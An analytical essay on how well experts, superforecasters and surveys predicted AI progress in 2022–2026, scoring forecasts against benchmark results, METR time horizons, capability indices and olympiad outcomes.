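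Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so general scepticism about new technology doesn't explain their low AI forecasts. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found a similar pattern within AI. Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of research output.

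The tournament's individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no good evidence that even the median beat the program. This is weaker support for trend lines than it seems because, as the Forecasting Research Institute explains, many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a program that predicts more of the same will do well on those.

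### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they already followed AI. Of the 421 who took part, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

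Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and another forecasting group. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which consists of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, the median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13, where 1 is a reference score set by human experts. The RE-Bench comparison is rough because the outcome covers only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models may not have been tested.

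The group's forecast was somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, and too low on OSWorld, which tests everyday computer use. Its largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, where it expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. Some respondents had thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because these might bring more scrutiny. They were forecasting what companies would announce as much as what models could do, so a low forecast of this kind is no reason to expect weak hacking ability.

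Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it, almost exactly the intended share. For the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% did. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised the level in all three. The Brier score for those medians is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

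The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the panel's fourth round, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the round closed.

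The test had only 15 problems, as a comment under the institute's post points out. A score of 14% means about two problems and 33% means five, so an error of three problems was enough to make it seem that progress the median expert had spread over five years had taken a few weeks. The forecasts were still clearly too low. When the panel made them, the leading models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems had been solved by one model or another, so a model that could solve all three would have scored 20%.

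In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters had expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

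Todd included his own forecasts, made as a LEAP panellist in August 2025. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected, and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but by his count the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. His count is higher than the institute's 33%, perhaps because the site keeps changing its problems.

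Todd's conclusion is probably right, but the timing of his review favours it. Record scores and fast-growing revenues rarely fall, so if a model beats a forecast for December 2026 in September, the forecast is already clearly too low. A forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until December has passed. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, which he thinks may prove too optimistic, has not reached its date yet. He also chose which forecasts to review and did not calculate a common score for each group.

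| Exercise | Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, for June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| | MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| 2022 tournament | MATH | 21.4% chance (experts), 9.3% (superforecasters) | Happened |
| | MMLU | 25% chance (experts), 7.2% (superforecasters) | Happened |
| | QuALITY | 43.5% chance (experts), 20.1% (superforecasters) | Happened |
| AI Digest survey, for end of 2025 | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
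| | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| | Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP experts, for 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% | at least 33% |
| Todd, for end of 2026 | FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September |

### How the baseline decided a FrontierMath forecast

A forecast of FrontierMath scores can depend heavily on where the forecaster starts measuring. The best score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 with a score of about 24%. A year later, the best score was 40.7%. A forecaster who then assumed another year of equal progress would predict about 79% for the end of 2026 if they measured from the score just before o3, but about 57% if they measured from o3's score.

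Adding the same number of percentage points each year soon gives scores above 100%. A common solution is to work in *log-odds*. For a score $p$, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and log-odds can rise without limit as the score approaches 100%. Equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed, by the same factor.

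The projected score depends on the starting point. From the 2% score before o3, the log-odds rose by 3.52, from −3.89 to −0.38 (about 41%), by the end of 2025. A second gain of the same size would bring them to 3.14, a score of 96%. Measured from o3's 24%, with log-odds of −1.15, the gain is only 0.78, and repeating it would bring the log-odds to 0.40, a score of 60%.

| Starting score | Forecast for end of 2026, equal steps in log-odds | Forecast for end of 2026, equal percentage points |
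|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 96% | 79% |
| 24%, o3 as measured by OpenAI | 60% | 57% |

The score was 94% by September, almost exactly on the steeper line and far from the shallower one. Both lines used the same method and the same final score, and their starting dates may have been only days apart. A forecaster who started before o3 was in effect assuming that every year would bring an advance as large as the first reasoning models, while one who started after it was assuming that 2026 would bring no advance of that size. Extrapolation alone can't show which assumption is right. The choice of baseline also mattered more than the choice of scale in this case, moving the log-odds forecast by 36 points.

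FrontierMath first appeared in late 2024, so there were no earlier scores to show which year was typical. An honest forecaster at the end of 2025 would have given the whole range from 60% to 96% and warned that the upper end was a serious possibility.

The scores also come from different tests. The 24% was OpenAI's own measurement of o3, while the highest score Epoch AI recorded for the model was about 18.7%. Starting from 18.7% would raise the lower forecast from 60% to 67%. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a new version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) states that Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 from the main set, which these scores cover. The 40.7% comes from the old version and the 94% from after the change.

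The 40.7% needs no adjustment if none of those errors affected the score. At the other extreme, if every faulty problem was impossible to get right, the best model at the end of 2025 had solved about 73% of the sound ones. The true gain in 2026 was therefore somewhat smaller than the published figures imply, and the near-perfect forecast of 96% was partly luck.

Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems, gives better evidence that most of the gain was real. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on the old version, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the new version, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%. The revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Even if all 19 had been impossible, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved about 62% of the rest, so corrections alone can't account for a rise to 98%.

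OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, so its models may have had an unfair advantage. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld. On Tier 4, it did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### Why forecasts are usually too low

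Todd attributes many of his errors to treating all percentage points as equal. When ability is growing steadily, he writes, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In log-odds the two steps are about 0.7 and 0.8, while going from 10% to 12% is only 0.2. Someone who sees a benchmark score rise from 2% to 4% in a year and expects 6% the next year will guess too low, even if progress doesn't speed up.

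Forecasters can use the right scale and still misjudge the rate of progress. The Hypermind forecasters expected MATH scores to rise from 6.9% in 2021 to 12.7% in 2022 and to just over 50% in 2025, which is close to a straight line in log-odds, rising about 0.7 a year. The shape was roughly right, but the slope was far too shallow. The log-odds of the actual scores rose by about 2.6 in the first ten months.

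An older trend can mislead forecasters about the rate of progress. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 would last, and that he often chose a forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one. That was a reasonable response to less than a year of evidence, since many bursts of progress fade. But if progress will either return to the old rate or continue at the new one, the halfway point may be the least likely outcome. A forecaster in that position would do better to publish both possibilities with a probability for each, so that readers can see how likely the forecaster thinks the faster rate is.

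Some forecasts started from outdated figures. AI Digest first gave respondents 55% as the current score on SWE-bench Verified and updated it to o3's 71.7% only several weeks later. Some respondents kept reasoning from the older figure. The survey also gave a revenue total of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's figure from August 2024. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct total. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold over the year.

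Even an up-to-date record score can be a poor baseline, because different models solve different problems. Before GPT-5.2 Pro attempted FrontierMath's Tier 4, the best single score was 19%, but models had together solved 13 of the 48 problems (27%). GPT-5.2 Pro then scored 31%. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the best models had each scored 7% and had together solved 20% of the problems before GPT-5.2 scored 33%. In both cases the combined score was closer than the record to the next model's score, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

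Forecasters can also overcorrect. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the AI Digest survey predicted in May 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. He now thinks he read too much into o3's sudden jump, although forecasters needed to take that jump into account to get 2026 right.

### Why the AI Digest group did better

The AI Digest group had several advantages over forecasters in the earlier contests. It had to look only a year ahead, while the 2022 tournament covered 2024 and 2030. The survey listed each benchmark's current score, though some were out of date at first. Many respondents worked in AI and followed the news closely enough to know about o3 within days. Steinhardt had similarly suggested that the experts did well in 2023 because people who volunteer a formal forecast are more likely to be well informed, and because they take more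 care than they would in casual conversation.

A short horizon can't be the whole explanation, because the Hypermind forecasters missed Minerva from less than a year away, and LEAP's experts predicted 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro about a year ahead. The closest thing to a direct comparison is on FrontierMath, where the AI Digest group's median for the end of 2025 was 40%. More than half a year later, with more information, most LEAP panellists still expected less than Todd's 32% for the end of 2026. Some of them may have used Epoch AI's lower measurements instead of OpenAI's.

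Survey respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. The survey therefore doesn't support the conclusion that people who expect powerful AI soon make better forecasts of it.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. People who answered before o3 came out gave a median about 30% below the final score, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because the two errors offset each other. If AI Digest had closed its survey a few weeks earlier, it would have produced another underestimate.

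Scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, so they are not five independent tests. A group that correctly guesses the general pace of progress will look good on most of them at once. The same group's forecast for revenue, where it couldn't rely on a benchmark, was too low by almost half. It also overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when the figure was about 0.6%.

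## How reliable are trend lines as a warning?

People who forecast AI by extending a trend line have usually predicted the direction correctly but misjudged the speed. The best-known line tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. METR published it in March 2025 with two growth rates, one for the whole period since 2019 and a faster one for 2024 onwards. A year later the faster rate was roughly right, but the slower one, which most people quoted, was too low by a factor of about four. It is even harder to tell whether a strong new model has broken the trend.

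### How METR builds a time horizon

The people whose times METR uses work with the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks with no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates. Then it runs the model on each task six times. The curve it fits to the results is logistic:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as $t$ increases. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

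Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and $\beta$ is 0.6. It should complete about 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. METR (2026) warns that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and a change at one end moves the other.

The curve also doesn't show how much a model's success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

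To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the fit many times on random samples of its tasks and runs. The estimated horizon barely changes between samples if a model fails many long tasks, but if it solves nearly all of them, the estimate depends on which few hard tasks are in the sample, and the upper limit can rise sharply.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The ECI uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. In its basic form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

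$$S_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. If an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, a third model that took tests with both can link them.

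Anthropic fits its version, the AECI, to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks connect its internal data to the public data, so AECI scores and public ECI scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could make the same model look stronger or weaker.

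Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon has doubled with each gain of about five ECI points, according to Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026). Forecasters use this relationship to guess the horizon of a model that METR hasn't measured.

### Which trend?

METR's original paper put the doubling time at 212 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its collection, which grew from 170 tasks to 228, and measured 14 of its 33 models again. The doubling time depends on both the collection and the starting year:

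| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the revision, because METR did not remeasure the oldest models and used their earlier figures in both columns. In the other rows, the trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. In Poleg's chart of METR's results file, the current fit gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The newest observation in that fit is from April 2026.

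It is possible to score the March 2025 rates as if they had been forecasts. The leading model METR had measured then was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with a horizon of about one hour. Extending each rate from there gives:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 212 days (rate since 2019) | 3.1 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Doubling every 118 days (rate since 2024) | 7.6 hours | 10.9 hours |
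| METR's measurement (95% interval) | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

The seven-month line falls below the whole interval for both models. The faster line falls within both intervals, though below the central estimates. In March 2025, METR had only a handful of models to support the faster line, which was a good reason for caution. But anyone who had taken that line seriously would have had a year's warning of roughly how capable these models would be at software tasks.

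### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, knew about both rates when she made her forecasts on 14 January 2026. The longest time horizon measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her rule of thumb of two doublings a year gave 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her median to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

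By 5 March, Ajeya Cotra thought this was much too low. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least once in six attempts and four every time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

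Cotra thinks she would have done better to extend the previous year's trend instead of the previous seven years'. Starting from five hours, the 118-day doubling time gives 43 hours by the end of 2026, and the rate for 2025 alone, a doubling every three and a half months, gives 54. Both are above her 80th percentile, so she had given less than a 20% chance to an outcome that a published trend predicted.

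That advice would have worked in 2026, but a single year of data can also mislead. The February 2026 forecast *METR Time Horizons* did use the recent rate, about a tenfold increase each year, but projected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning was that companies had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, and would have less room to do so once it took up a sizeable share of their budgets. The forecast also allowed for a speed-up, and the trend line gave no way to tell which would happen.

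Cotra's original forecast may never be properly scored, because almost her entire range lies above 16 hours, the most that METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* made the opposite error. The scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI could automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A later update from the group put the pace at 70% to 90%.

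Part of the difference comes from how the project averaged its results. The first grading covered 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The same predictions and outcomes could therefore have produced a grade within the later range. The authors preferred the lower figures because they didn't want computing power to dominate the result.

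The project also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, where the scenario had done badly. *AI 2027* had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Removing a result like that raises the average. The project also removed old predictions about computing power, but those had mostly been on pace. It began to grade the speed-up from AI inside companies separately from the speed-up available to the public.

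Some of the rise may be real, since the later grading covers several months in which the leading models improved quickly. But the move from 65% to 80% is not a measured acceleration, because the authors changed the test in between.

The accuracy of a time-horizon forecast can depend heavily on which trend line is used to grade it. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace expected from a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace expected from their published curve, which contained a graphing error. A reader who relied on the published curve would have concluded that AI was far behind schedule, when progress had nearly matched the model's central run.

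The AI Futures Project has since reduced its reliance on time horizons. It wants to forecast the *automated coder*, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would have. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last. METR notes that changing this assumption can move the project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The project now gives most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and also uses revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which the project finds somewhat encouraging, but its researchers chose the inputs to each by judgement and admit that their existing views may have influenced those choices.

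### Was Claude Mythos Preview a break in the trend?

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave forecasters a hard case. To look for a break, Anthropic picked a recent model, fitted one straight line to its AECI scores up to that model and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for two of the three possible breaks:

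| Break placed at | Earlier growth (points a year) | Later growth (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The higher ratio depends almost entirely on two models released 61 days apart. Over 61 days, a slope of 67.4 points a year is a gain of about 11 points. A three-point error in either score would change the slope by 18 points a year, more than the entire earlier rate of growth. An error of that size would not be large for the newer model, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure it and reported wide error bars. The release date matters almost as much. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

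METR's figures put the same model, Mythos Preview, roughly on trend. METR's estimate rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to at least 16 for Mythos Preview, and 61 days of progress at the usual rate, a doubling every 129 days, would have raised it to nearly 17. But the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours, the top of the Mythos Preview range would mean the horizon was doubling every four weeks, and the bottom would mean that Mythos Preview was the weaker model. Errors partly cancel when METR compares two models on the same tasks, so the comparison is a little more reliable than these ranges suggest, but not reliable enough to settle whether progress had sped up. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR, who had already warned about the Opus 4.6 estimate that "when we say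 the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

The two organisations had also tested different versions. METR measured an early version from February or March, while Anthropic's index used the one it launched on 7 April. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some hacking tests. The paper had predicted a horizon of 40.3 hours from the AECI score, and Forecasting AI Futures had converted the steepest slope into 87 hours. METR's interval excludes 87 hours for the early version, but its tasks couldn't have confirmed either number for the later one.

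The choice of comparison also mattered. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's public index. A reader commented that the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's scores, so the two results were not independent. Anthropic's result compared the model with earlier Anthropic models, while the Epoch result compared it with the best models from any company. Anthropic had been behind its competitors, and a company that catches up will show a jump in its own record even if the frontier keeps moving at the same speed.

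Todd considered four explanations. The result might be a fluke, perhaps combined with some catching up. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it could not increase as fast again. The model might have learned general skills in planning and correcting errors that would make longer tasks steadily easier. Or AI might already be speeding up Anthropic's own research. He thought the first two were the most likely, and suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

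The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days after the Mythos announcement. Its AECI score was back on the old trend, and Forecasting AI Futures concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. But in November 2026, after studying Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

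So the trend did break, at about the rate given by the more cautious of the two lines. The ratio of 4.3 was mostly noise. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

It took about seven months to establish this. In that time Anthropic finished training three more internal models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* dates to between July and October. Outsiders were at a particular disadvantage. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue for a single step at Mythos followed by normal progress, which the internal models rule out.

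### How much does the measurement problem matter?

In an August 2026 audit, Costa argues that the public record is too thin and too dependent on one source to support precise dates. The shortage of data mainly affects forecasts that use training compute, because few systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon. The forecasts by Cotra and METR don't need compute estimates because they plot time horizons against release dates. But a trend line based on dates doesn't show why progress is happening, so forecasters can't use it to tell when the cause is about to run out or grow stronger.

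A more serious problem for these trend lines is that the doubling time depends on which of METR's two task collections is used. In Costa's fit, one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. Dividing the old doubling time of 109 days by 1.2 gives about 90 days, and METR reported 89 after its revision. The apparent acceleration in January 2026 therefore came almost entirely from the change in tasks and was not evidence that AI had sped up.

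The size of that correction is uncertain. With seven models, Costa's 95% interval for the factor runs from 1.02 to 1.39, which would put the converted doubling time between 78 and 107 days. Costa estimates that METR would need about 31 models in common to detect a 10% distortion reliably. The calculation also treats the old measurements as exact, although they were not.

The larger change in 2024 still stands. Even on the old tasks, horizons for models released since then doubled every 109 days, compared with 196 days over the whole period. The evidence for this change does not come entirely from METR, whose programme supplies most of the measurements in the audit. The ECI, which uses different tests, sped up by a similar proportion at about the same time. That is some reassurance, although both measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark, and AI companies train heavily on such tasks.

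### Benchmarks and real work

Naam objects instead that time horizons estimated from the ECI are much longer than those on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give AI. Both companies have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at these tasks. Naam uses these figures to estimate that the horizon at an 80% success rate is about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. The corresponding ECI estimates are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

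Much of this gap is to be expected. METR times people who are new to a project, to make the comparison with AI fair. An engineer who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast, so a task that counts as five hours in METR's collection might count as half an hour inside OpenAI. That leaves a further factor of three or four, which METR partly explains. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and it found that models do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

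Other evidence also shows that a horizon measured on one kind of work doesn't apply to another. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software. In an OpenAI test built from paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which ought to reflect how long it takes, had no relation to whether a model could do the job, and METR says it still doesn't know why.

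If the gap were constant, it would delay the warning without making it wrong. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or less than two years at the rate since 2023. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend lines implied. This is the most damaging part of the critique, since METR claims to measure the growth rate well. It also has the least evidence, because it relies on five months of data from one company, where staff choose what to delegate. As models improve, people tend to hand over harder and vaguer work, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were improving quickly. The benchmark figures in the comparison are also extrapolated, in a range where METR has few tasks.

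For now, the benchmark trends look like a reasonable guide to abilities with a clear test of success, such as making a program run, but a poor guide to how much of an office's work AI can take over. People who need a warning need to know about both, and a single number can't describe the two.

### What METR still stands by

Other critics criticize how METR built its trend line. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the tasks only cover software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the sample of people METR timed was small and biased. These are good reasons to distrust any particular horizon, but they give less reason to doubt the growth rate. The 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, and an error that made every human time twice as long would leave the doubling time unchanged.

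METR defends its work on much the same grounds. The error in its estimate for a single model has historically been about a factor of two in either direction, and reasonable changes in how it averages the human times could shift results by more than a quarter. But its tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so these errors barely affect the long-run slope. The longest tasks are an exception, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its revised collection. If its estimates for the others are consistently too long or too short, it may have misjudged how fast AI sped up in 2025.

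The leading models are now at the top of the range. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the revised collection as nearly saturated. METR could write longer tasks, but it had already spent several researcher-years measuring how long people take, and those measurements were still incomplete. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one of its staff expected the difficulty of this work to grow exponentially and the results to become less meaningful.

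Cotra explains why the measured time horizon might suddenly shoot upwards. A person debugging a program has to hold the whole problem in mind, so ten people can't usefully split an hour of that work. But a team would normally divide a project of several months into pieces. If AI agents can reliably do each piece and keep good records, they may be able to complete projects of almost any length, and the measured horizon would rise sharply without a matching leap in ability.

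METR has therefore tried measuring money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300 on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, so there is far too little data for a new trend line.

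## Why did so few people foresee AI's results in mathematics?

Most forecasters expected AI to take many years, often decades, to solve the famous open problems of mathematics, but it solved several in the autumn of 2026. Forecasters had watched models get better at contest problems, but generally assumed that problems nobody had solved would require a different kind of ability. Little evidence contradicted them until May 2026, about four months before AI solved a problem with a million-dollar prize.

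### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which some of the world's best high-school students attempt six problems over two days. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its system had scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Few mathematicians had expected AI to get that good so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

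In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Their Brier scores are (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Answering 50% would have earned a better score, 0.25. The experts thought gold was almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, though the two groups' scores are similar.

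Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had made a public bet on the same result. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be at least 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. If AI won gold, an observer who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because he had given it twice the probability. If AI failed, the observer would trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92/84). Christiano later accepted that nobody should change their mind as much as the doubling implied over one question.

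Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano gave it 8%. Yudkowsky won, but both did worse than a coin flip, with Brier scores of 0.71 and 0.85. Christiano had looked up old problems and medal thresholds, and reasoned that AI might get gold in a year when the problems suited it. He therefore gave it less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. He was right to forecast gold and the hardest problem separately, because both systems in 2025 solved the first five problems perfectly and scored nothing on the sixth, which was by far the hardest.

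Higher estimates were available. Christiano guessed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%, and one reader of his post found it at 58% on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The reader thought this was far too high and placed bets that lowered it to 40%.

A clear warning came in July 2024, when DeepMind's earlier systems scored 28 on that year's olympiad, one point short of gold, although people had to prepare the questions for them and they ran over the time limit. According to comments on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders became more confident after that result and again after OpenAI described its first reasoning model.

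Public language models gave a weaker signal. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted shortly before the 2025 contest that the best of them could solve two of the six problems on a similar American exam. In one test on the 2025 olympiad problems, the best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. Two researchers then led the same model through a series of steps, with hints on two of the problems, and it solved the same five problems as the winning systems. Much of the ability was already in a public model, and better elicitation could have revealed it.

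### Forecasts for open problems

An olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. Forecasters who ask about open problems usually choose the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

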